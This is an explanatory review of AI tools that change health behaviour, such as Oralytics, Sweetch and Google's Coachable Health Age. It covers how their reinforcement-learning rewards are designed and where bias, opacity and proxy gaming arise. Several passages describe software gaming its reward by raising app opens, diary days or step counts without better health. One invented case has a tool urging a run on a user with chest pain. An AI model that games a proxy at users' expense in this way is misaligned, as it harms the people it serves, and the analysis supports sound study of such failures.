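# Bias, opacity and proxy gaming in AI tools that change health behaviour

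## How the tools work and three ways they can fail

Behaviour change tools are software meant to improve people's health by changing what they do. They run on phones, watches and connected devices such as electric toothbrushes, and they target daily habits such as walking, sleeping, eating, brushing teeth or taking medicine. A simple tool sends everyone the same reminder at the same hour. Tools that use artificial intelligence (AI) select what to tell each person and when, and many adjust that selection as data come in. Researchers have recorded modest gains from them, often in daily steps and over a few weeks or months. But these tools can serve some users badly because the data misrepresent those users (bias). Outsiders may be unable to find out why a tool acts as it does (opacity), and a tool can raise a measured number without improving anyone's health (proxy gaming).

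### Kinds of tool

Personalisation does not require machine learning. *Responsible data selection method for algorithmic personalization of health apps* lists simpler alternatives: an app can let users choose their own settings, let a therapist choose them, or follow if-then rules that a developer wrote in advance. These methods are enough for much of what dental apps do. *Mobile Applications for Oral Health Promotion in Adolescents*, a review of 25 studies, found that timers, reminders, educational videos and game elements were common. In several of the reviewed trials, app users had healthier mouths than teenagers who got traditional instruction, while in others, improvement was similar with and without the app.

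A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a more ambitious tool that repeatedly decides, from the person's current situation, whether to send support and which kind. In a stop-smoking example from *Missing data in microrandomized trials*, the tool chooses every two hours of the waking day between an easy coping exercise, a harder one and no prompt, and it can use the user's reported stress to decide. Developers can fix the decision rules or let the software revise them through reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Google has tested a tool of this kind on Fitbit users, and university researchers built MiWaves, which picks moments to message people aged 18 to 25 about cutting down on cannabis. Both ran as trials, and Chaput, Lopes and colleagues (2026) observe in *Is it Time to Better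 Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* that most AI projects in the field are still at the testing or pilot stage.

Conversational coaches, by contrast, are on general sale. Google took its Health Coach out of preview on 19 May 2026 at $9.99 a month or $99 a year. The coach runs on Gemini, Google's large language model (software that generates text from patterns in vast amounts of writing). New users describe their goals, routine, equipment and injuries in an opening conversation. The coach can then draw on fitness and sleep measurements, nutrition and menstrual-cycle records, location, local weather and, in the United States, medical records that the user chooses to share. It suggests workouts, answers questions at any hour and sends unprompted nudges. *‘The coach suggested I ditch my dog’* (Blake, 2026) reported that some users have called its advice "unhinged".

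### One day of a learning tool

Oralytics is a research app that prompts people at risk of dental disease to brush better. Its developers have published its model, starting values and malfunctions, so outsiders can follow it step by step. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 79 patients of dental clinics at the University of California, Los Angeles, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors and spent 70 days in the trial. Twice a day, the software decided whether to send a prompt to the participant's phone, making 140 decisions per person. According to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the planned messages offered feedback on past brushing, dental facts, or the chance to win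 a gift for oneself or for a charity.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains the basic terms of reinforcement learning, with Oralytics as one of its cases. The *state* is the information about the person that the software uses when it makes a decision. Oralytics uses four facts: whether it is morning or evening, how well the person brushed over the past week, how often it sent prompts that week, and whether the person opened the app the day before. The *action* is the option the software picks, which in Oralytics is either to send a prompt or not. The *reward* is the number the software tries to maximise. In Oralytics, this is a measure of brushing in seconds, adjusted for the effect a prompt may have on later days. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into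 a probability for each action.

The Oralytics policy rests on a simple sum. For any state, the model estimates the gain from prompting, meaning the expected reward with a prompt minus the expected reward without one:

gain = b₀ + b₁ × (evening) + b₂ × (recent brushing) + b₃ × (recent prompts) + b₄ × (opened the app yesterday)

The software learns the weights b₀ to b₄. It keeps a bell curve of plausible values for each weight, and these combine into a bell curve for the gain. Suppose tonight's curve centres on 5 seconds with a standard deviation of 10. About 69% of the curve lies above zero, so Thompson sampling, the standard method, would send a prompt with probability 0.69. Oralytics uses a smoothed version of the same calculation. The choice is deliberately left partly to chance, because if the software always took the action that looked best, it would stop collecting evidence about the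 other one and could never correct an early mistake.

All participants share one set of weights (pooling), because 140 decisions are too few to learn a separate rule for each person. The developers also had to supply a starting guess, which was that prompts would help only people who had opened the app the day before.

A participant might have averaged about 28 seconds of good brushing per session over the past week, received prompts on a fifth of occasions and not opened the app yesterday. Early in the morning, a scheduled job collects the latest brushing and app data. The toothbrush uploads its record only when it is on its charger, so the data arrive in batches. The software matches past decisions with the brushing that followed and stores the results. It then works out the participant's current state, calculates the probability of sending each prompt and randomly decides using those probabilities,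 for example, to send nothing this morning and a prompt tonight. It also draws up a backup schedule for every remaining day of the trial. When the participant opens the app, the phone downloads the new schedule and sets the notifications. If the participant doesn't open the app, the phone keeps using the last schedule it received.

The prompt goes out in the evening. Trella and colleagues report that it is sent an hour before the brushing time the participant gave at enrolment, but Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describing the same trial in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, report that it is sent at that time. Either way, the reported time was often a poor guide. Gullapalli and colleagues counted 1,808 half-day windows that contained both a prompt and a brushing session, and in 47.6% of them the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. The brushing data are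 collected on a later morning. On Sunday morning, the software recalculates the weights from all participants' accumulated data and uses the new policy for the coming week.

Trella and colleagues (2024) tested whether Oralytics had learned anything by repeatedly re-running the trial in a simulation where prompts had no effect in a chosen state, then comparing those runs with the real trial. The evidence of learning held up in two states. Prompts helped people like the participant above in the evening, after a week of poor brushing and few prompts, with the app unopened. They did not help in the morning after a week of nearly ideal brushing and frequent prompts, with the app opened the day before. Both findings fit poorly with the developers' starting guess. Another pattern that looked like learning was no stronger than chance would produce. The trial had no comparison group without the app,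 so these results help assess when to send prompts but do not show how much Oralytics as a whole improves brushing.

In a follow-up trial, the software learns when to send a prompt rather than whether to send one. Each prompt now has a fixed 50% chance of going out, and the software predicts the person's brushing time from past sessions. Gullapalli and colleagues report on timing, which is only a proxy for better brushing, in the first 20 people to finish. The scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of the windows with a brushing session, compared with 49% for the times that participants had reported.

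### Why the software learns from stand-ins

People build such an app to reduce tooth decay, which is the *distal outcome*, the later result they want. The *proximal outcome* is what happens soon after a prompt, such as that night's brushing. Software usually learns from the proximal outcome because it needs a number after each action, and the toothbrush supplies one for every decision. Seventy days is a short time for decay to show. Even if a dentist examined every participant at the end, the examination would give one result for 140 decisions, with no way to tell which prompts had contributed to it.

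How well this works depends on how closely the two outcomes are linked. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* advises researchers to choose a proximal outcome whose effect on long-term health is already well established. Brushing fits this advice fairly well, since dentists recommend it to prevent dental disease. The link is less direct in MiWaves, which used engagement with the app and its messages as its reward. Engagement must lead people to try the suggested strategies, and those strategies must reduce their cannabis use. A measurable quantity that stands in for health in this way is called a *proxy*, and each extra step between the two is another point where improving the proxy may fail to improve health.

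### Bias, opacity and proxy gaming

A tool is biased when its data or design misrepresent some users, so that it works worse for them. The developers of Oralytics meant it for "marginalized individuals" at risk of dental disease. Yet its trial excluded people who had no smartphone and data plan, had no home Wi-Fi, were not fluent in English, or had living situations too erratic for steady data collection (Trella and colleagues, 2026). Each rule has a practical reason, but as a result the shared weights reflect no data from some of the people the app is for. Mogles, Joel-Edgar and colleagues (2025), in *Editorial on the Research Topic*, relay the broader criticism that developers test most digital health applications on highly educated people with higher incomes.

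A tool is opaque when users, clinicians or auditors cannot find out what it optimises, why it acted or what has changed in it. Many wearables combine heart rate, sleep and activity into a single "readiness" or "recovery" score, which people use to decide whether to train hard or rest. *Heart rate variability–guided endurance training* reports that manufacturers largely do not disclose how they weight these measures. Manufacturers may also revise the algorithms in periodic updates, according to *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability*, so a score of 70 in March may not mean the same as a score of 70 in June. A learning tool can be open to inspection, as Oralytics is with its five published weights.

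Proxy gaming, also called reward hacking, means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve the outcome it stands for. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how language models fail evaluations, traces it to omissions and artefacts in the measured objective, and notes that it does not require malice in the software. The designers of a low-salt diet app, for example, could not automatically record whether a user picked the low-salt option, so they rewarded the software for app use. They defend this as a good proxy in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), but concede that by the last month a user who has changed their diet may need the app less. Software rewarded for app use could then favour messages that bring people back to the app over messages that help them manage without it, although the designers do not report that this happened.

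These failures make one another worse. Suppose a diet app learns one shared rule for choosing messages from 900 office workers and 100 night-shift workers, and is rewarded whenever a user opens it. It can send a message that helps the user plan the next meal or one that announces a badge. Everyone opens the app more often after a badge message, so the app shifts to badges. The office workers have a canteen with a low-salt option and eat much as before. The planning message had kept the night-shift workers away from the vending machine, and without it they eat more salt.

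The reward has risen in both groups, so an auditor who breaks it down by occupation will find nothing wrong. Only measuring salt intake in each group would expose the harm. If the company also keeps its reward and message log secret, outsiders cannot tell that app opens were the target, and they have little reason to check salt intake.

Oralytics showed milder hints of the same problem in real use. Because phones fetch a new schedule only when someone opens the app, the people who open it least get the most outdated decisions. The newer timing method also did worse than the old fixed times for one participant with very irregular hours. Gullapalli and colleagues found no clear link between the new method's benefit and age, gender, race or ethnicity, although an analysis of 69 people could easily miss one.

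### The case for AI coaching and the case against it

The argument for these tools begins with how little help most people get. In explaining Google's product, Patel and Thng (2025) write in *How we are building the personal health coach* that a doctor may tell a patient with diabetes to lose weight without connecting them to a nutritionist or fitness coach. The company argues that everyone should have a trainer, a nutritionist and a sleep coach, as top performers do. Software can reach people whom no human-led programme has enrolled, and adding another user costs little.

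Chaput and colleagues credit personalised nudges in a Singapore programme of more than 84,000 people with a 6.2% rise in daily steps over 12 weeks. They also summarise Google's randomised trial of over 13,000 Fitbit users, since published in a journal as *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026). In that trial, people whose nudges came from reinforcement learning walked 200 to 300 more steps a day, after one and two months, than people who received random or fixed messages. That gain is small compared with the roughly 1,800 daily steps that Chaput and colleagues cite for giving people wearables. It might still matter across millions of users if it lasts, but there is little long-term evidence so far.

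Sceptics doubt the theory behind these tools. In 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the wellness entrepreneur Arianna Huffington announced an AI health coach. Sadowski (2024) replied in *Why an ‘AI health coach’ won’t solve the world’s chronic disease problems* that the idea treats chronic disease as a sum of individual choices. On that view, a busy professional needs a reminder to eat a salad and a poor person needs to hear that fast food is unhealthy. Sadowski argues that social conditions such as access to health care, decent food and free time can matter far more, and a coach would not change these even if it worked as its makers promised.

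The step counts measure individual behaviour over weeks, so they do not refute Sadowski's objection, which is about disease across whole societies. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since Chaput and colleagues, who want public health agencies to take up AI, accept that no app can fix economic and social causes on its own. Whether an app is likely to help depends on why a person is not doing the healthy thing. The Oralytics developers attribute missed brushing to forgetfulness and lack of motivation, and a well-timed message may help with either. It is very unlikely to help when the obstacle is a twelve-hour shift or a neighbourhood with nowhere to buy vegetables.

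## Choosing what the tool is rewarded for

Health outcomes come too late and too rarely to guide each prompt, so the designer of a learning tool has to choose a proxy to reward. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, treats the proxy's effect on lasting health as a separate question, which a rising reward cannot answer.

### How a proxy and its goal come apart

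Some proxies are only weakly related to their goal. Step counts are a poor measure of a swimmer's fitness, so software rewarded for steps gets little information about whether its messages help that person. The result is mostly wasted time. Reverse causation is harder to spot. People walk more when they feel well, so step counts and health can rise together even when the walking has not improved health. Software rewarded for steps may then raise the count without making people healthier.

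A tool also acts on one person at a time, whereas many correlations compare different people. A correlation across people can be the reverse of the correlation within one person. Arigo, Jake-Schoffman and Pagoto (2024), in *The recent history and near future of digital health*, cite research on adolescents and social media. Adolescents who used it more had better well-being in their relationships, yet for any one adolescent, more use went with lower well-being. A designer who saw only the comparison between adolescents would have wrongly rewarded more use.

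Other proxies leave out something that matters. Software rewarded for short hospital stays can send people home too early, as Zhao points out, and a reward for taking medicine can ignore whether the medicine is helping. Some health systems have used past spending on care as a stand-in for medical need, which has built racial disparities into risk scores. In each case, the software can score perfectly on the proxy despite the omission. A running app rewarded only for weekly distance, for example, can score well by encouraging someone to run on an inflamed knee.

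A proxy can also be sound when the designer picks it but fail once software starts to optimise it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the most diligent diary-keepers on a diet app lose the most weight, because writing a meal down makes them think about it. The designer therefore rewards the software for every completed diary day. The software learns to offer a "same as yesterday" button instead of asking about lunch, because the button gets more days completed. Completed days go up, but users stop thinking about what they eat. Earlier data would not have revealed this problem, because they were collected when users had no quick way to fill in the diary without thinking.

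A simple way to check a reward is to change it slightly and retrain the software. If a small change produces very different behaviour, Zhao argues, the designer has found a flaw in the objective and should not simply pick the version that scored best. The check can miss flaws, because several versions of the reward can produce similar behaviour and all leave out the same harm, such as injury to a user's knee.

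### What a designer can measure

Engagement is the easiest candidate to collect, because the app logs every opening and tap for every user, with no extra device and no questions to answer. Low engagement is also a fairly good warning sign, since an app that nobody opens cannot do much through its screens. Whether engagement makes a good reward is harder to judge, and the next part discusses this.

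Self-report can capture things that no sensor records, such as craving, pain or what was in a sandwich. But the people who stop answering may be the ones who have given up on the tool. Answers also depend heavily on the question. In *Smartphone-Based Telemonitoring for Better Oral Health With Toothbrushes*, a six-month trial, two groups of 50 people rated a smart toothbrush. In one group, 46 people said that their brushing had improved, compared with 38 in the other, but the first group was less satisfied. Software rewarded for satisfaction could therefore have favoured a different programme from software rewarded for perceived improvement, and neither answer measures plaque. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's reply calls for the same caution.

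People's own reports of how much they engage with a tool can even differ from the logs. Arigo and colleagues describe a ten-item questionnaire on engagement with digital health tools whose scores were not associated with recorded use, either at the time or later. They leave open how closely the two should match, since a person can open an app often and pay it little attention.

Sensors that record the behaviour itself don't rely on users' memory, and they produce a reading at every session. For many tools, these readings are the best available reward. But they cover only what the device can detect. Users in the smart-toothbrush trial named inaccurate recognition of the brush's position as its most inconvenient feature. Combining several readings into one health score doesn't remove the sensors' limits, and it requires designers to choose how much weight to give each reading.

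Clinical measures such as blood sugar, blood pressure or dental plaque are the closest to health itself, but the results come slowly. *Impact of connected toothbrushes on patient perceptions of brushing skills* describes a trial of 80 people in which examiners checked plaque and gum inflammation at the start, after three weeks and after six. That is too seldom to judge individual prompts, so clinical measures work better as a check on the reward than as the reward itself. The software can learn from daily behaviour while the developers check whether plaque or blood sugar changes along with it.

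### Does more app use mean better health?

Arigo and colleagues report that many studies find people who use a health app more do better, but that little is known about how much use is best. A recent example comes from Sweetch, a fully automated app for people with prediabetes (blood sugar that is raised but short of diabetes), which uses reinforcement learning to adapt its push notifications. In a randomised trial of 368 people, the app was no worse, within a preset margin, than a programme with human coaches at reducing diabetes risk.

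Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, then looked only at people in the app group, 151 of whom had usable results at 12 months. They counted the days on which each person opened the app during the first 11 months and split the group into thirds. Light users opened it on 49 days or fewer and heavy users on more than 175. The main outcome was a composite. A participant had to keep a long-term measure of blood sugar, HbA1c, below the diabetic range all year and also do at least one of the following:

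- lose 5% of body weight
- lose 4% while averaging 150 minutes of physical activity a week
- lower HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points.

Heavy users' odds of reaching this outcome were 2.59 times those of light users (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 6.01), so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain. If, hypothetically, 30 in every 100 light users reached the outcome, an odds ratio of 2.59 would mean that about 53 in 100 heavy users did, with a confidence interval of 32 to 72.

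Participants chose how often to open the app, so heavy use may reflect differences that existed from the start. Heavy users had a median age of 65, against 52 among light users, and started with a lower body mass index. The result held after Lalani and colleagues adjusted for starting body mass index, blood sugar and activity. They did not adjust for age, because too few people had reached the outcome to support a larger model. They also had no measure of motivation, which could easily lead someone both to open an app and to eat less.

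Weight loss may also lead people to use the app more. Someone who loses three kilos in the second month has an encouraging graph to look at for the next nine, while someone who has lost nothing has a reason to stay away. The count of app days ended before the final weigh-in, but that doesn't rule this out, because people's weight could change while the days were still being counted. Lalani and colleagues raise this possibility and say that readers should not take the association as causal.

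Other findings in the same analysis suggest that app openings are a poor target. The middle third of users did not do significantly better than the light users on any outcome. Heavy use was not significantly linked to physical activity. However, the typical participant already did 250 minutes a week at the start, which left little room to show a gain against a target of 150. Notifications can also work on someone who never opens the app, and counting openings does not capture this.

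Of the 128 participants who said which features had helped them, 64 chose the digital scale and 37 chose the push notifications, which are the part the AI personalises. If heavy use did help, regular weighing may have been the useful part. If the tool were rewarded each time someone opened the app, a glance at the leaderboard would count as much as a weigh-in.

Even if every voluntary visit to Sweetch improved health, extra visits prompted by the software might not. A company could test this by randomly assigning people to versions that encourage return visits more or less strongly, then comparing their blood sugar. The Sweetch analysis includes no such comparison. MiWaves and the low-salt diet app both learn from app use, so they depend on prompted use improving health.

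How much people need to use a tool is a better question than how much they use it. Michie, Yardley and colleagues (2017), in *Developing and Evaluating Digital Interventions to Promote Behavior Change in Health*, call this "effective engagement", meaning enough engagement to achieve the intended outcome. They drew their recommendations from a workshop of 42 researchers, clinicians, developers and funders. They accept that use and results correlate, but say the association is often not strong. For some people, one thorough session is enough to start a habit, while others need brief prompts for years. If the reward grows every time someone opens the tool, no amount of use is ever enough, and a person who learned what they needed and left counts as a failure.

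Studies of what people do inside an app also give little support for rewarding a plain count of use. Peuters, DeSmet and colleagues (2025), in *Adolescent Engagement With a Multicomponent mHealth Tool*, followed 159 Belgian pupils, aged about 13 on average, who had a Fitbit and a lifestyle app for 12 weeks. The app's chatbot used fixed rules rather than AI. The researchers sorted the pupils into four groups: those who mainly watched the app's video story, those who used its other features, those who mainly wore the Fitbit, and 72 who used almost nothing. Changes in health behaviour did not differ between the groups. This is weak evidence of no effect, because pupils spent an average of only 26 minutes in the app over the 12 weeks.

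Peuters and colleagues also cite a digital programme for young adults recovering from a first episode of psychosis. Those who kept using both its therapy and its social features improved, while those who kept using only the social features did not, even though a simple log would have shown both groups as engaged.

### The Oralytics reward

The designers of Oralytics had a toothbrush with sensors and could reward brushing directly. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, set out the calculation before the main trial:

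brushing quality = seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180

reward = brushing quality − cost of prompting

The reward includes a penalty for sending prompts because Oralytics uses a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses actions based only on the immediate reward. The designers assumed that a prompt can help tonight's brushing or do nothing, but cannot make it worse. The harm comes later, when people who get too many prompts grow annoyed or stop noticing them (habituation). Without the penalty, the algorithm would not account for that harm, and little would keep it from sending too many prompts.

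Silence costs nothing. A prompt costs something in two situations, and if both apply the costs add up:

- The person has averaged more than 111 seconds of good brushing over the past week and has received prompts on more than about half of occasions.
- The person has received prompts on more than about 80% of occasions, however well they brush.

Both averages give more weight to recent days. The 111-second figure is the median brushing time in an earlier study of 32 people, with times over two minutes counted as two minutes. The scientific team chose the two prompt rates because it expected good brushers to lose patience sooner.

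In an example with invented numbers, someone has had a prompt on nine of the last ten occasions, so the software applies a penalty of 40 to sending another. It predicts 100 seconds of good brushing tonight without a prompt and 110 with one. Sending the prompt scores 110 − 40 = 70 and not sending it scores 100, so the tool doesn't send one. After a quiet week the penalty would be zero, and the same 10-second gain would justify a prompt. A prompt would also be justified, even with the penalty, on a night when the person is likely to forget to brush. If the software predicts 30 seconds without a prompt and 110 with one, the gain of 80 outweighs the penalty of 40.

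The real software follows this logic more loosely. It chooses partly at random, so a poor case for prompting lowers the probability of a prompt, but not to zero. It also learns from rewards with the penalty already subtracted, and summarises them in the five-weight sum described earlier. That sum cannot reproduce a sudden jump at 80%, so it discourages prompting at lower prompt rates too.

To decide how large the two penalties should be, the team ran simulated trials, each with 72 artificial users modelled on 13 real people whose brushing they had recorded in an earlier study. None of the 13 had received prompts, so the team had to assume how strongly each user would respond, based on the size of other influences on brushing. They also had to assume how users would tire of prompts. A user who got too many became a fifth less responsive in the mildest version and stopped responding in the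 harshest. A week with fewer prompts restored the original response.

Software with no penalty did worst in every version. But the simulated users tired of prompts under exactly the conditions that triggered the penalty, so the result shows that the penalty works if people behave as the designers assumed, but provides no evidence that they do.

The best settings also depended on which users the team looked at. For the quarter of users who brushed worst, the cost aimed at good brushers worked best at zero, since they hardly ever brushed well enough to trigger it. Trella and colleagues (2022) planned to set both costs at 100 as a compromise and to reconsider as more data came in. For someone who would brush well for 111 seconds anyway, a cost of 100 always outweighs the benefit, because they can gain at most 69 more seconds before reaching the maximum of 180.

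The brushing score also has gaps. Dentists recommend brushing for 120 seconds, but the reward keeps rising until 180, so the software still earns credit for a third minute. The score leaves out time spent pressing too hard but doesn't penalise it. Two minutes of gentle brushing therefore score 120 even when followed by a minute that is hard on the gums.

The score also leaves out which teeth the person brushed. The team considered including this, but the brush had to be connected by Bluetooth and near its dock, and only about 82% of pilot sessions produced the data. Someone could therefore brush the same front teeth for longer and still get the full score. The cost term also leaves out how people felt about the prompts, because it counts only the prompts sent.

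The trial's analysis may or may not show whether people skip teeth when they brush. The US trial registry entry, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (Shetty, 2022), gives the main outcome as a score for the whole routine, including how much of the mouth the person covers. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the main analysis in terms of brushing quality, the same quantity that goes into the reward. If the analysts keep the reward's definition, their result will also leave out skipped teeth. An outcome that the designers kept out of the reward is a stronger test.

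### Penalties and hard limits

The penalty for prompting lowers the tool's reward for sending a prompt but doesn't prevent it from sending one. This is a reasonable way to limit annoyance, because one prompt too many is a small harm that may be worth accepting for someone who has stopped brushing.

The same method is dangerous where the harm is serious. Zhao advises against representing strict clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because the software can trade them off against other rewards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an exercise app earns 40 points when a user goes for a run and loses 50 if it urges a run on someone who has reported chest pain that day. For a user with chest pain who is certain to follow the advice, the message would lose 10 points overall, so the app doesn't send it. Then the marketing team doubles the points for a challenge week. A run now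 earns 80 points and the penalty is still 50, so the same message would gain 30 points and the app sends it, even though nobody decided that chest pain mattered less.

A hard limit removes an option before the software compares points. If the user has reported chest pain, the tool cannot suggest a run, however many points a run would earn. But this works only if someone has foreseen the danger and the tool can detect it. A rule that checks a symptom form will miss chest pain that the user mentions only in a chat. Limits can also be too rigid for everyday matters. A cap of three prompts a week would withhold a fourth from someone about to forget their medicine.

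Oralytics combined the two approaches. Besides the penalty, its team set upper and lower thresholds for the number of prompts a participant should receive. Staff checked the counts on a dashboard every day and contacted the engineers if a number looked wrong, but the thresholds did not block anything by themselves. Trella and colleagues (2026) report that checks of this kind never found a breach in Oralytics or in MiWaves. That is reassuring about the two trials, but the checks remain untested on a tool that sends too many prompts.

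The team also limited the probability of sending each prompt to a fixed range, so that it could never reach zero or one. This lets the software keep learning, and in a toothbrushing app the worst result is an unnecessary message. In a tool whose actions can injure someone, a minimum probability would guarantee that the harmful action sometimes happens. Trella and colleagues (2024) note that in such cases, such as giving a drug, trial designers restrict the available actions according to the participant's current state. The dangerous option has to be removed before the software assigns any probabilities.

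## Checking whether a health score can be raised without better health

The Oralytics reward measures one behaviour. A tool that aims at general health needs a broader target, and developers may be tempted to use a single score that combines heart rate, sleep and activity. Goodhart's law applies to such a score too, so developers should check whether the formula lets it rise without better health before software optimises it.

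Google Research introduced Coachable Health Age in November 2026. It is a good case to practise on because Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) published its formula and some of its failures. The system has a score, a model that forecasts what a person's sensor readings would be if their habits changed, and an optimiser that ranks plans by their forecast score. A language model then turns the top-ranked options into a 12-week coaching plan.

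### How the score works

The score is an age in years. A healthy 45-year-old might have a health age of 43:

health age = actual age + (sum of weight × log hazard ratio for each input) ÷ 0.1

A hazard ratio compares the rate at which people with a given reading develop a disease with the rate among people at a reference reading. At the reference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the input adds nothing. Dividing the total by 0.1 converts it into years, which assumes that the risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. The ratios come from separate studies of different illnesses, including diabetes for steps and heart failure for resting heart rate, so a "year" in this score combines several risks.

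The weights are 0.88 for sleep, 0.71 for resting heart rate, 0.70 for active minutes and 0.48 for steps. They are below 1 because the inputs overlap. People who walk a lot also tend to log more active minutes, and full weights would count the same advantage twice. With these weights, the inputs have the following effects:

| Input | Adds nothing at | Effect of other values |
|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 60 beats a minute or fewer | 70 beats adds 0.54 years and 90 adds 2.0 |
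| Daily steps | 8,000 | Each 1,000 fewer adds 0.61 years; 9,000 or more takes off 0.61 |
| Sleep | 6 to 9 hours a night | Each hour below 6 adds 1.6 years; each hour above 9 adds 2.6 |
| Active minutes | Under 115 a week | 245 takes off 1.9 years; 500 or more takes off 2.7 |

The following example is this reference's own calculation. A 45-year-old has a resting heart rate of 66, walks 7,000 steps a day, sleeps 7.5 hours and logs 245 active minutes a week. Heart rate adds 0.33 years, steps add 0.61, sleep adds nothing and active minutes take off 1.91, which gives a health age of 44.03. The person then starts getting up at five to train, reaches 500 active minutes and sleeps 6 hours. For active minutes, the change is:

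0.695 × (log 0.68 − log 0.76) ÷ 0.1 = −0.77 years

The lost sleep adds no penalty, so the health age falls to 43.26. The person sleeps ten and a half hours less a week and exercises at most four and a quarter hours more, or about half that if the exercise is vigorous, because a vigorous minute counts as two. They could cut their sleep further, to about 5 hours 31 minutes a night, before the penalty cancelled out the gain.

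This trade may not be bad for the heart. The extra exercise probably helps, and the formula follows a published study of sleep and heart disease in scoring all sleep from 6 to 9 hours the same. But the formula leaves out sleep's other effects, such as keeping a driver alert. It also conflicts with a modified version of the American Heart Association's heart-health score, one of the measures Lee and colleagues used to check it, which gives full marks only for 7 to 9 hours of sleep.

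### Forecasting the effect of new habits

The forecasting model, SensorWM, was trained on the weekly Fitbit records of about 97,000 people. It treats steps, sleep and cardio exercise as behaviours a person can choose. It treats most of the other readings, including resting heart rate and active minutes, as results to predict.

The model first compresses a week's readings into a list of 128 numbers, which Lee and colleagues call the state. It then predicts the next week's state:

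next state = current state + M × (current state − previous state)

The model calculates M, a grid of numbers, from the current state and that week's behaviour. M can make the person's recent trend continue, speed up, fade or turn. The model uses each week's prediction to forecast the next, up to 12 weeks ahead, and a separate step converts the results back into heartbeats and minutes.

In this equation, behaviour affects the forecast only through M, which multiplies the latest change in the readings. If someone's readings were identical in the last two weeks, that change would be zero and the forecast would stay flat whatever plan they followed. Real readings always move a little, but a plan's projected benefit could still depend on whether the user had a cold the week before.

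In tests on people whose data was not used in training, the model scored an average R² of 0.664, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting the average. For resting heart rate it scored 0.88, compared with 0.70 for repeating the last reading. These are good results, but the model was given the steps, sleep and exercise that people actually recorded in the weeks it was forecasting, which made the forecasts easier.

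The optimiser has the harder task of predicting what would happen if a person behaved differently. People walk more after recovering from an illness, so the model can overestimate how much walking improves health. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the forecasts as associations rather than proven effects of changing a habit.

### How the optimiser ranks plans

For each person, the optimiser tries many combinations of steps, sleep and exercise. It compares the health age forecast for each one with the forecast if nothing changes, then ranks the plans:

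rank score = projected years gained ÷ (1 + effort)

Effort measures how far a plan departs from the person's own habits. The optimiser divides each proposed change by how much that behaviour usually varies for that person, squares the result, and sums the squares for the three behaviours. For someone whose steps typically vary by 1,000, adding 1,000 a day has an effort of 1 and halves the plan's rank score. Adding 2,000 has an effort of 4 and divides the score by five. In one case that Lee and colleagues describe, the most ambitious plan had a predicted gain of 6.7 years, but the optimiser chose one with a predicted gain of 1.3.

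The system has other safeguards. The formula has plateaus, so nobody can earn unlimited credit by walking all day, and the four main inputs together can take at most 3.29 years off a person's age. The optimiser cannot propose more than 9 hours of sleep. It checks plans against safety limits and the person's own record, and it drops any plan projected to gain 0.1 years or less. It can recommend only behaviours, so it cannot tell someone to lower their heart rate.

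### Two failures that experts found

The first failure affected people who walked at least 10,000 steps a day but slept less than 7 hours. They needed rest, yet the optimiser sometimes proposed more steps. The formula gives no direct credit for steps above 9,000, which should have prevented this. But extra steps also go into the forecasting model, which may then predict a lower resting heart rate or more active minutes, and both improve the score.

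By the published formula, a forecast drop of only two beats a minute, from 66 to 64, is worth 0.11 years, which is just enough to keep a plan in the ranking. Lee and colleagues had deliberately set no upper limit on steps because of these indirect effects. The check against each person's record didn't help either, since some of these walkers had past peaks above 16,000 steps.

The sleep plateau probably made things worse. The 354 people in the study who fitted this description slept 6.2 hours on average, which the formula already treats as ideal. In an invented example, 45 more minutes of sleep would lower such a person's heart rate by one beat per minute, and 1,000 more steps would lower it by three. The optimiser would drop the sleep plan, which gains 0.05 years, and keep the walking plan, which gains 0.16. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting steps according to how active a person already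 is, but that would not lead the optimiser to recommend sleep.

The second failure affected people with low activity, short sleep and a high body mass index. Some plans projected that their health age would be 4 to 5 years younger after 12 weeks. Clinicians called this too optimistic, and one objected that half an hour more sleep or a modest increase in steps was unlikely to work that fast in someone very unfit.

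Part of the problem is that the formula converts a new step count into years immediately, although the studies behind it compared people's disease risk over much longer periods. Double counting may also have contributed. When Lee and colleagues sorted people into groups for the expert review, they used a version of the score without the weights that correct for overlap. In that version, 3,000 extra daily steps take 3.8 years off an inactive person's health age, compared with 1.8 years in the weighted version. If the plans also used the unweighted version, some of the promised improvement came from counting the same benefit twice.

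### Evidence for the score and the plans

The score carries some information about health. Lee and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.51 with the modified heart-health score, compared with 0.41 for PhenoAge, an age estimate based on blood tests. Some of the 0.51 correlation comes from shared data, because two of the seven parts of the heart-health score, sleep and activity, use the same wearable readings. The score's correlation with a separate measure of metabolic risk, which uses no wearable data, was 0.36.

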